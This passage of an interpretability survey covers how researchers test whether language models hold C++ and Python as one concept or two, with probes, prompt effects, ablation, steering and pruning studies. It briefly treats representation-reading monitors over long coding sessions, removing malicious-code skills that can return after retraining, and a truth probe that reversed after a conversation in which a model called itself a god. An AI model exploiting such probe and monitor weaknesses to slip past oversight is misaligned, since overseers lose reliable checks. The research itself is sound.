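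Ponde and colleagues then tested whether an instruction naming the distinction would make it clearer in the models' representations. They put an instruction such as "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:" before each sentence and averaged over only the sentence's own tokens. F for the tweets fell slightly, from 0.416 to 0.389 in gpt-oss-20b (p = 0.058) and from 0.492 to 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). For computer science and Shakespeare in gpt-oss-20b, F fell from 1.238 to 1.157 and remained significant.

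They suggest that an identical prompt draws all the representations towards a common region and compresses the differences between the sets. But F stays the same if every point shifts by the same amount or all the distances shrink by the same factor. The small drops in F may be noise; if they are real, the prompt must have changed the two spreads by different factors. BERT was not trained to follow instructions, so its result is weak evidence about prompting in general. The experiment also used only one wording per pair, and other changes of context can have larger effects.

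The study also covered two image classifiers. Photographs of roads in Turkey produced measurably different activations from photographs of roads in India, while photographs of sleeping and standing cats produced nearly the same activations. Most people would still call all of the roads one concept. Similarly, a reliable difference between the activations for C++ and Python would not be enough to make them two concepts.

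### From the outcome to a verdict

For the C++ and Python programs, the researcher can combine a probe with a dip test on held-out problems. In the table, the *control* is the same probe trained on shuffled labels or on labels that match a suspected shortcut.

| Probe on held-out programs | Held-out programs along the C++–Python direction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| far above the control | two peaks, one for each language | two clusters |
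| far above the control | one broad peak, with the languages towards opposite ends and other languages spread between them | a continuum |
| above the control | one peak, with the two languages heavily mixed | one cluster with a readable label |
| no better than the control, and the permutation test finds no difference | one peak | no difference found |

A continuum differs only in degree from one cluster with a readable label, so the researcher should report the accuracy as well as the verdict. A verdict of two clusters also depends on which programs are in the data. Data with only C++ and Python programs might show a gap that programs in C, Java and Go would fill.

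A layer with two peaks along the C++–Python direction might still have a wider gap between sorting programs and file-handling programs. To claim that language is the main way the layer groups programs, the researcher should also cluster them without labels and check whether the clusters match the languages. A separability ratio close to 1 would suggest that other properties matter more.

A small sample gives only weak evidence that there is no difference. If a probe is right on 50 of 100 held-out programs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Without a probe, the tweets in Ponde and colleagues' study could still belong in either of the last two rows.

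## Repeating the test under a different task or context

A test result can depend on the task in two ways. One is *analyst-side* task dependence, in which the representations stay the same but the analyst's purpose determines which of them count as similar. Suppose a team runs 200 programs through Llama 3.1 8B and saves the representations. One engineer uses them to build a filter for source code, and another uses them to pick a compiler. The engineers need different boundaries even though they work from the same numbers.

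Suppose the team runs the model again with "What language is this program in?" in front of every program. The numbers change, and the C++ and Python programs may end up further apart. This is *model-side* task dependence. Further training can have the same effect. A researcher can detect such changes only by running the same items again.

### The same programs under several instructions

The crossed design of 100 problems suits this test because each problem appears in both languages. The researcher runs the whole set several times, with a different line in front of the programs each time:

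- no instruction
- "What language is this program in?"
- "What problem does this program solve?"
- a reworded version of each question
- "What is the capital of France?"

The question about France shows how much any extra text changes the result, and the reworded versions show how much the result depends on the exact wording. The line has to come before the program, because a question at the end would not change the model's representations of the program's tokens.

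Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, used this kind of design with three language models and three models that also accept images. One dataset has 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. They asked the model for either the topic or the emotion and recorded the representation at the last token of the prompt. Across the datasets, items grouped more clearly by a property when the question was about that property, and the effect grew towards the top layers. Ponde and colleagues found little effect from an instruction, perhaps because they averaged over each sentence's own tokens.

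The model is about to answer at the last token, so joyful stories may group together there partly because they all lead to the word "joy". To test for this effect with code, the researcher can ask the model to name the programming language by letter, with A meaning C++ in half of the runs and Python in the other half. If C++ programs with the answer A are closer to C++ programs with the answer B than to Python programs with the answer A, the grouping reflects more than the next word.

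### Movement without regrouping

A prompt can move every point a long way without changing the groups. Take four programs, with one invented coordinate for the language and one for the problem:

- C++ sorting: (0, 0)
- C++ file handling: (0, 3)
- Python sorting: (1, 0)
- Python file handling: (1, 3)

| Change to all four points | Distance between the two C++ programs | Distance between the two sorting programs |
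|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Add (10, 10) | 3 | 1 |
| Rotate, then double all lengths | 6 | 2 |
| Stretch the language axis to five times its length | 3 | 5 |

Each program's nearest neighbour solves the same problem until the language axis stretches. After that, the nearest neighbour is in the same language.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted transformations to predict the representations under one prompt from those under another, and tested the predictions on new items. Adding one fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the movement, although it cannot change how the items are grouped. Stretching different axes by different amounts recovered some of the new grouping, and a general linear map, which can also mix dimensions, nearly reproduced it. The largest movements came from switching between an irrelevant question and a relevant one, so the size of the movement is a poor measure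 of regrouping.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer a possible reason for the large fixed vector. They trained small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting the rolls of a biased die. For tasks from the training data, the representation was roughly a sum:

representation ≈ average + task vector + token vector

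While the task was still uncertain, the model used a mixture of task vectors, weighted roughly by each task's probability given the text so far. For new tasks, it used directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. If each representation were exactly the sum of a token vector and a task vector, changing the task would shift all tokens equally and leave the distances between them unchanged. Tokens can therefore regroup only if the task affects some of them differently from others.

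A linear map that flattens no direction also preserves linear separability. If an instruction changes the representations roughly like this, a retrained probe should still separate C++ from Python, even when the nearest neighbours have changed. A probe trained under the old instruction may fail because its direction or threshold no longer fits.

Standardizing the data separately for each instruction can also hide regrouping. For the four invented points, standardizing each row separately would undo the stretch and make the first and last rows identical. The researcher should therefore calculate one set of standard deviations and use it for every instruction.

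Numbers are a real example of points that move but keep their arrangement. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other tasks. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, the main directions of variation for one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation in another. But the numbers had nearly the same arrangement in each task once the researchers allowed for rotation and scale. The average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after shuffling the numbers. Tasks about odd and prime numbers matched the others less well on a related measure. A boundary between concepts can therefore survive a change of task even when the direction that separated them in the first task barely works in the second.

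### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024) is an early comparison of prompting and training. Doimo, Serra and colleagues gave several models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In one condition, five solved examples came before each question (*few-shot prompting*). In another, the models saw no examples but had been trained further on similar questions (*fine-tuning*). The two methods gave similar accuracy.

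The researchers clustered the last token's representations with an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. They scored the match between clusters and subjects from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In Llama 3 8B, the best score rose from below 0.27 with no examples to 0.82 with five. It reached 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. All these best scores came from early layers. Fine-tuning mainly affected the second half of the network, where questions with the same answer letter formed clearer clusters.

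So the same questions could group by subject or by answer, depending on the layer and on how the researchers had prepared the model. But the examples may explain part of the grouping by subject. They came from a pool of five per subject, so questions on one subject probably followed the same five examples in varying orders. Putting C++ examples before C++ programs and Python examples before Python programs could create two clusters in the same way. Using the same examples before every program would avoid this problem.

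Newer work makes the contrast between prompting and training less sharp. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used only an instruction to produce groupings by task in late layers. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that when a prompt contains examples, representations of the same task first draw together and then spread out again in later layers. The format also matters. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Opielka and colleagues found that function vectors clustered by concept for open-ended questions but not for multiple-choice ones.

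Training can also make a distinction hold more consistently across conditions. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". A hidden rule sometimes changed without warning, reversing all the correct answers. Lower layers carried stable information about which word the model had seen, while higher layers carried more about which rule applied. Fine-tuning the models on sequences from the task improved a probe's performance by about 13% on conditions left out of the probe's training.

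That kind of probe test would work for code too. A researcher could train a language probe on programs under two instructions and test it on other programs under a third instruction.

### What predicts how far context moves a word

For the average C++ and Python programs, a change of context gives

new difference = old difference + (shift of C++ − shift of Python)

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured such shifts for single words in 23 models from six families, with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. They treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context where the word appears. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge.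 The shift is the word's representation in one of those five sentences minus its representation in the neutral one.

The words shifted in similar but not identical directions. A typical shift was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with roughly 90 degrees for random directions. This fits the finding that a fixed vector accounts for much of a prompt's effect. The shifts still varied from word to word, and the strongest single pattern accounted for only 7% to 15% of that variation.

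Two properties of a word helped predict its shift. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in the four models reported in detail). More concrete words, such as names of physical objects, stayed closer to the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41). These relationships are reliable but weak. A correlation of −0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ranking, so neither property predicts a particular word's shift well.

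The researchers also tested whether the pattern of shifts carried over from one model to another. They used Qwen2.5 7B to find which words shift in similar ways. Then, in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the shift of each held-out word from that model's shifts for similar words. The predictions were clearly better than chance for both the size and the direction of the shift, while predictions with shuffled weights were near chance.

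The method still needs measured shifts for 80% of the words in the new model. Only the knowledge of which words move alike carries over, so a researcher cannot copy a shift measured in Qwen into Llama. The study did not cover programs. If the pattern holds for them, a result in one model is a reason to expect similar context effects in another, but researchers would still have to rerun the test.

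### Words rearranged by examples in the prompt

Context can also give words an arrangement unrelated to their usual meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025; a different Park from the one in the WordNet study) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid or a ring. They never described the layout to the model. The prompt was either a long random walk on the grid, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours, or a series of neighbouring pairs from the ring.

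With enough examples, plots of the words' average representations in Llama 3.1 8B resembled the grid or the ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but around layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the prompt. Whether a test found the two words to be close would therefore have depended on the layer tested.

The researchers measured the change with the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the representations of words that are neighbours in the layout. This energy was lowest shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The way accuracy rose could not be explained by the model only copying pairs from earlier in the prompt. But neighbouring words also appear next to each other in the prompt, so each word's representation may contain some information from its neighbours, and that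 alone could produce some of the layout.

Strong associations from training persisted alongside the new arrangement. When the words were days of the week in scrambled order, the usual weekly ring remained in the two directions with the most variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. A test based on overall distance would mostly have detected the usual week, even though the model had learned to follow the scrambled order.

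How representations change also depends on the type of prompt. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a grid of 36 words. With longer walks, the path through successive representations became straighter in the middle layers, and predictions improved. In prompts made of separate questions and answers, the straightening was inconsistent and did not track accuracy.

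A new arrangement may also be of little use to the model. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). The models usually chose a valid next word when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after it. The representations matched the layout about equally well in both cases.

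In a harder task, the models had to learn a rule such as "move two places down the grid" from examples. The best accuracy was about 40%, on a grid of 16 words. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Therefore, even if a prompt regrouped C++ and Python, the model might not use the new groups.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

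A model's representations can still separate two categories after the categories have switched sides of the boundary. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's representations to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Some training examples came from a prompt that told the model to give opposite answers, to keep the classifier from simply learning which answer the model would give.

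They then placed questions after two existing conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model made claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the classifier's scores reversed, with false answers now on the "true" side. For general questions, the scores stayed mostly stable. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

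| Questions | Correct with an empty prompt | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |

Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing, which seems more plausible than a lasting change in its stored knowledge. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The study used few conversations. It also measured the representations after the answer was already in the text, so it cannot show that they caused the answer.

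Low accuracy in our test can therefore have two explanations. If a probe for C++ and Python is right 50% of the time after a long conversation, its direction no longer carries the label. If it is right 10% of the time, the direction still separates the languages, but with the labels reversed. Retraining the probe on programs from the same conversation would show whether the boundary has been lost or has moved or reversed.

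### Which units serve which task

The evidence so far concerns where representations lie. *Ablation* can show which units a network needs for each task, by setting chosen units to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a small network that answers 36 kinds of question about the same 350 animals. For example, given "elephant" and "category", the network should answer that an elephant is an animal.

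The network has a separate layer that represents the task, and the researchers switched off different combinations of its units. They gave each combination a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy with those units off. Suppose there are two units, and only unit 1 matters:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 95% | 19 |
| on | off | 95% | 19 |
| off | on | 50% | 1 |
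| off | off | 50% | 1 |

Unit 1 is on in 38/40 (95%) of the total weight, and unit 2 in 20/40 (50%). The *importance* of a unit is 1 minus the entropy of that share in bits, which gives 0.71 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. A unit that interferes with the task also scores high, because it is nearly always off in the successful combinations.

A unit's importance correlated with its activity at 0.66, but many highly active units had little importance. Two tasks can therefore activate the same units without depending on them equally. If a C++ program activated the same units when the task was picking a compiler as when it was finding memory leaks, that would not show that both tasks used the same distinction. The method is much harder to apply to a language model, which has no separate task layer and far too many combinations of units to try. The researchers propose an approximation for larger networks,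 but their results come from the small one.

### When a boundary belongs to the model

Every measurement has some context, since even an empty prompt is one. So a boundary can be called a property of the model only if it persists across a stated range of contexts. These invented results show the share of programs whose nearest neighbour is in the same language:

| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
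|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 55% |
| "What language is this program in?" | 99% | 97% |
| "What problem does this program solve?" | 93% | 8% |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 95% | 57% |

Suppose that a retrained probe identifies the language almost perfectly in all eight cases. Grouping by language is a property of model A, at least for short instructions like these, while model B groups by language under only one instruction. But the languages are separable in model B under every instruction, so separability can be a property of the model even when the grouping depends on the prompt.

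If even one relevant instruction removes the grouping, the claim that it holds for the model in general is false. Finding the grouping under all four instructions tested would support a claim about similar instructions, but is weak evidence about long conversations or prompts full of examples. A fine-tuned copy has different weights, so the researcher should test it as a separate model.

How stable the boundary must be depends on its use. If a tool always puts the same question before a program, the boundary only has to hold for that question. If a monitor reads representations throughout long coding sessions, the boundary must still hold after hours of conversation, so the test should include programs from late in such sessions.

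## Checking whether the model uses the boundary

A boundary that persists under every instruction may still have no effect on what the model writes. C++ and Python programs have different representations at layer 15 partly because they contain different characters, and later layers may not use that difference. Researchers can check whether they use it by changing the representations while keeping the input text the same.

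### How a cluster can be idle

Suppose a later layer decides whether to write a semicolon by adding up two coordinates from layer 15, each multiplied by a weight. These numbers are invented:

| Coordinate | C++ average | Python average | SD within each language | Weight | Effect on the semicolon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |

Coordinate A separates the languages into two clusters 10 SD apart, but its weight is zero, so closing the gap would not change the decision. The decision depends entirely on coordinate B, which accounts for only about 0.2% of the squared distance between the averages. A measure based on distance would therefore almost entirely reflect A, but intervening on each coordinate would show that only B affects the decision.

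Information the model doesn't use, like A, can survive for many layers because each layer adds to the existing numbers and doesn't have to erase them. Sakata and colleagues may have found such information in one model, where they could read the taxonomy of organisms well but few of their edits worked.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) found a similar case for code in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*. They looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that specialise in one programming language, first using an existing method that picks neurons active mainly on one language. Setting the 2,549 neurons it picked for C++ to zero lowered the share of C++ problems the model solved within three attempts only slightly, from 47.6% to 45.9%.

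They then ranked neurons by each neuron's activity multiplied by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the neuron affects the model's error. Removing the 2,290 C++ neurons found this way reduced the score to 6.7%. The model could therefore write C++ without most of the neurons that the activity method had picked, even though those neurons were good indicators of C++.

### What an intervention adds

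Removing part of a representation tests whether the model needs it for a behaviour, and adding it tests whether it can produce that behaviour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a removal method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a direction, removed it from the representations and measured the change in performance.

A part of a model can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Removing as few as five reduced performance on mathematics or code by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. But when they kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, the model also did poorly on the task.

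Every removal needs a control, because removing almost anything can do some damage. When Yin and colleagues removed 2,290 random neurons, the C++ score fell from 47.6% to 31.1%. So of the 41 points lost by removing the C++ neurons, only about 24 were specific to those neurons. A removal that has no effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using what was removed, because another part of the model may have compensated.

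### The transfer test

The *transfer test* asks whether an intervention developed on C++ also works on Python:

1. Choose a behaviour to measure, such as the share of programming problems the model solves.
2. Find a part of the model that matters for C++, or build a vector, using C++ as the only code and prose as the contrast.
3. Remove the part or add the vector, and measure the effect on C++, Python and ordinary prose.
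4. Do the same with random parts or vectors of the same size, and subtract their average effect.
5. Repeat the test starting from Python.

The second step must not use Python, because searching for neurons that matter more for C++ than for Python picks out whatever differs between the two languages. That makes it much more likely that the test will find two concepts.

These invented numbers show the four possible outcomes of a removal, in percentage points after subtracting the control:

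| Change for C++ | Change for Python | Change for prose | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −38 | −1 | one concept |
| −40 | −2 | −1 | two concepts |
| −40 | −39 | −35 | neither, because the model needs this part for text in general |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | neither, because the part is idle or another part took over |

Without the prose column, general damage would look like evidence for one concept. Results can also fall in between. If C++ lost 40 points and Python lost 20, half of the effect would have transferred, and the languages would probably share only part of what the model uses. The same table works for an added vector, with gains instead of losses.

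Yin and colleagues ran something close to this test on five languages. Here are their results for two of them, as the percentage of problems that Llama solved:

| Neurons removed | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| 2,290 specific to C++ | 6.7 | 48.2 |
| 2,290 at random | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| 4,656 specific to Python | 29.3 | 7.9 |
| 4,656 at random | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| 12,087 important for all five languages | 0 | 0 |
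| 12,087 at random | 14.6 | 21.3 |

Removing the C++ neurons did not harm the model's performance in Python. This suggests two separate concepts, but the selection favoured this result, because a neuron counted as specific to C++ only if its score for C++ was at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. Removing the 12,087 shared neurons stopped the model from solving anything in either language. That could mean that the model has one concept of code or that the removal caused general damage, and the experiment included no test on prose that could distinguish the two. The safest reading is that Llama needs some neurons mainly for C++ and others for every language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* found exclusive neurons harder to identify for languages that closely resemble others, such as C# and Java.

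Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, ran a transfer test with steering vectors. They started with Python and TypeScript programs for which StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, correctly filled in a missing type, such as `float`. They then made harmless edits, such as renaming a class, until the model gave a wrong type. The steering vector was the model's average representation before the edits minus its average after them. They added this vector to the model's representations of other edited programs, all of which it got wrong without the vector.

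| Edits | Python fixed by a Python vector | Python fixed by a TypeScript vector | Python fixed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| All kinds of edits | 36% | 27% | 16% |

With the random vector's effect subtracted, 94% of the benefit transferred for renamed types (75 of 80 points), but only 55% for all kinds of edits (11 of 20). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a mechanism for predicting types that works across languages. The result for renamed types supports this well. It also supports treating Python and TypeScript as one concept for this task, though the model may still distinguish them for other tasks. Lucchetti and Guha did not test C++, which puts the type before the variable's name instead of after it.

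### Pruning code out of a model

Researchers were removing coding ability from models before most of these studies, partly in the hope of removing dangerous skills the same way. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron a score:

score = average activity on code / average activity on general text

Activity here ignores the sign, so a strongly negative value counts as much as a strongly positive one. They removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in case other parts of the model had taken over, and repeated this 50 times. After each round, they measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly in code and in the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered out most of the code.

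In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on code had fallen by about 80% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. In four models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, pruning the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made the largest gap between the two losses 46 to 60 percentage points. Pruning attention neurons made it 28 to 47 points.

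So code was only partly separable from prose. Removing Python while keeping code in general worked less well. That comparison was harder by design because the general code dataset included Python, so even a model that had lost only Python would have lost accuracy on it. Removing Python while keeping C++ would be a better test of our boundary.

We also can't tell from the scores what the pruned models lost. Pochinkov and Schoots note that it could be knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted like code. They did not retrain the models to see how quickly the skill would come back.

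### Skills spread over shared parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, wanted to cut a large model down to a small one with a single skill. They found that skills were often spread over many neurons and tangled together, which made this harder than it would be if each skill had its own neurons.

The researchers first trained small networks on artificial tasks, each of which was to say whether the number of 1s among certain input bits was odd. Two groups of tasks used entirely different bits. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least for one group, stopping when accuracy on that group could no longer recover to 98% with a little retraining. At that point, accuracy on the other group could still partly recover in many of the networks, but not in others. The networks differed only in their size and random starting point.

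Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama 3.2 1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. Removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python did less damage at first than removing neurons at random. But after about 5,400 steps of further training on Python, the two versions performed almost identically. The researchers found no sign of separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least with this method of ranking them.

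I think the artificial tasks provide the stronger evidence. In Llama, targeted pruning's early advantage over random pruning suggests that some neurons mattered more for Python, and the further training may have rebuilt what random pruning destroyed. The researchers didn't measure what happened to Llama's other skills.

These results make it harder to show that a model holds two skills separately. If removing some neurons destroys the model's C++ skill but spares its Python skill, the C++ skill may still return after a little training, because much of what supports it lay outside those neurons. C++ should therefore stay impaired after a short period of retraining before we conclude that the model holds the two skills separately.

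They also weaken the opposite claim, that shared neurons imply a shared concept. The two groups of artificial tasks shared neurons even though they had nothing in common. So if removing neurons damages both C++ and Python, the languages may share neurons without sharing a concept. Suppose the model represents something about C++ by the direction (1, 1) across two neurons, and something about Python by (1, −1). Removing either neuron damages both, but removing the direction (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) untouched, because the two are at right angles. The transfer test is therefore worth running on directions as well as on neurons.

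A skill can depend on both a few specialised parts and many shared ones, so Bair and colleagues' five attention heads don't necessarily contradict this. Bair and colleagues also found *universal heads*, whose removal damaged many skills at once. Training also affects how easily a network can be separated. Michaud and colleagues made their small networks easier to separate by training them further on one group of tasks, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. After that, the other group's skill did not recover.

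### Features without one consistent effect

A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often has a clear description, such as "C++ code", which makes it look like an ideal target for an intervention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether removing the same feature has the same effect each time. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

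For each feature, they took up to 64 prompts that activated it, removed the feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then compared the directions of these changes, which would all be roughly the same if the feature worked like a simple switch.

They distinguished two kinds of feature by the tasks in which the model used them. *Value-like* features help the model recall a fixed fact, such as which country Paris is in. *Pointer-like* features help it operate on whatever the prompt contains, such as by copying an earlier word.

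| | Features with enough data | Effect in one consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 |

Of the 239 pointer-like features, 74 had effects scattered over many directions, and 159 fitted none of the tested patterns. The value-like features more often had effects confined to a few directions, with between 14% and 36% of them doing so, depending on the SAE.

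The model still relied on the pointer-like features. Removing 20 of them together reduced its accuracy on a rule-following task from 100% to 18%, while removing 20 similarly active features left it at 92% on average. The effect of changing these features varies because later layers combine the change with the rest of the prompt. For example, the model may use the same feature to copy "apple" and to copy "car", but it has to raise the score of a different word each time.

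For our test, this means we can't learn much about a C++ feature's effect in other prompts by removing it in one. The feature may still have a consistent role. Suppose removing it lowers the score of `std` in one place and of `;` in another. These changes are at right angles, but both make the model less likely to write C++. The transfer test should therefore measure whole results over many prompts, such as whether the program is in C++ and passes its tests.

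Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one fairly small model and chose features by task rather than by how clear their descriptions were. The proportions could be quite different for features that describe programming languages.

### When the tests disagree

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, compared reading a label with removing the neurons behind it. They used four groups of school and university subjects, including biomedicine and quantitative reasoning. A linear probe identified the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy. But none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity on one subject.

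Armstrong and colleagues then removed the 2% of neurons most selective for each subject. This damaged that subject at most 2.4 times as much as the others. They call the damage flat, which seems a little strong for a ratio of 2.4, but the subjects clearly did not have separate machinery.

The results were very different for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Removing the neurons for one of these divided the typical probability of the correct next token in that kind of text by about 6 to 29, beyond the effect of removing random neurons, and had almost no effect on the other three. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate neurons form when two kinds of text use largely different tokens. If so, C++ and Python might fall somewhere in between, since they share many but not all tokens.

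Removing the code neurons also reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, although the problems were in English. Few people would call code and arithmetic one concept. They may share something narrower, such as working through steps in order or handling digits and symbols. So when an intervention transfers from one set of text to another, the researcher should test other kinds of text before naming what the two sets share.

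The two tests could disagree about C++ and Python in either way. The languages might form two clusters even though the model relies on one mechanism to sort a list in both, so that removing it damages both. Or they might form a single cluster because the difference between them is small compared with everything else that varies, as with coordinate B, even though that difference determines which language the model writes. The tests can disagree without either being wrong, because one measures where the representations lie and the other measures what the model does with them.

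The purpose determines which test should count:

| Purpose | Test that should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a compiler from the model's representations | probe on held-out programs | The tool reads the difference itself, so the model doesn't have to use it. |
| Discover groups that nobody has proposed | clustering and tests for a gap | There is no candidate boundary to intervene on yet. |
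| Make the model write C++ instead of Python | added vector, on new prompts | The vector has to change the output. |
| Stop the model from writing malicious code in any language | removal with a transfer test, repeated after retraining | A skill that remains in Python, or soon returns, defeats the purpose. |
| Explain how the model writes code | interventions on directions and on neurons | An idle difference explains nothing about the output. |

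The memory-leak claim from earlier is like the compiler example if a separate tool reads layer 15 and uses the result to determine whether to run the checker. If the model itself controls whether the checker runs, the researcher needs to intervene and measure how often the model runs it.

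## A full case: programming languages in code models

Nobody seems to have run every step of the test on C++ and Python. Researchers have run many of the steps separately, on different models and often on other languages, so the opening question has an answer for some purposes but not others.

### Which studies include C++

Rahman and colleagues built concept vectors for both C++ and Python, as did Wendlinger and colleagues. Yin and colleagues removed neurons for each language, and Diera and colleagues compared the two with nine others. Both languages appear in all the experiments in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, by Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, and in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, by Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), which groups 19 languages into families.

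Other studies can suggest what to expect from C++, but none of them tested it. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) used Python, Java and Go. Lucchetti and Guha used Python and TypeScript. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) studied only Python, and *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) added Rust. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) used no programming languages.

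Only Yun and colleagues used clustering to compare C++ with Python, and they clustered whole languages. Sharma and colleagues clustered single tokens of code. None of these studies tested for a gap between C++ and Python programs in a language model's representations.

### Clusters of languages

Yun and colleagues listed 21 features of programming languages, such as loops, exceptions and class definitions. GPT-4o wrote 100 snippets for each feature in each language. The researchers used embedding models to compute one vector for each snippet, averaged the 2,100 vectors for each language, and clustered the 19 averages.

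One of the six clusters contained C++, C, Java and Swift, and another contained Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript. Three embedding models gave similar groups. But the researchers chose the number of clusters with the elbow method, which Dalvi and colleagues had found unreliable, and the silhouette score was 0.41, below the 0.5 that usually counts as reasonable clustering.

Averaging also hides how much the programs overlap. Averages of 2,100 snippets can look clearly different even if a classifier could hardly tell individual snippets apart.

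Diera and colleagues also compared averages, but in the middle layers of three code models, after centring the representations and matching the programs for length. Python was close to Ruby in all three models. C++ was close to C in two and less so in CodeLlama. In every model, Python was also closer than C++ was to English descriptions of programming problems. In both studies, C++ fell near C and Python did not, though Yun and colleagues put Ruby in a different cluster from Python.

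### What the middle layers have in common

Kargaran and colleagues asked CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate code snippets between seven programming languages. They read the intermediate layers with the *logit lens*, which treats a layer's representation as if it came from the last layer and converts it into probabilities for the next token. They then checked which of the most likely tokens were English words or keywords from 22 programming languages.

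In the first half of the layers, neither kind of token had a noticeable probability. Both rose sharply from around layer 15 and became more likely than the correct token, which overtook them near the end. English words were the most common. Among individual languages, the target language was the most common, followed by languages such as C++ and C#. For example, when CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, the intermediate layers gave `range` and `until`, which are not keywords in either language.

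This suggests that the model represents something about a loop before it selects the syntax. It is weaker evidence that the model works in English, because words such as "for", "while" and "return" are both English and code. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists, so a token is more likely to match one of their keywords.

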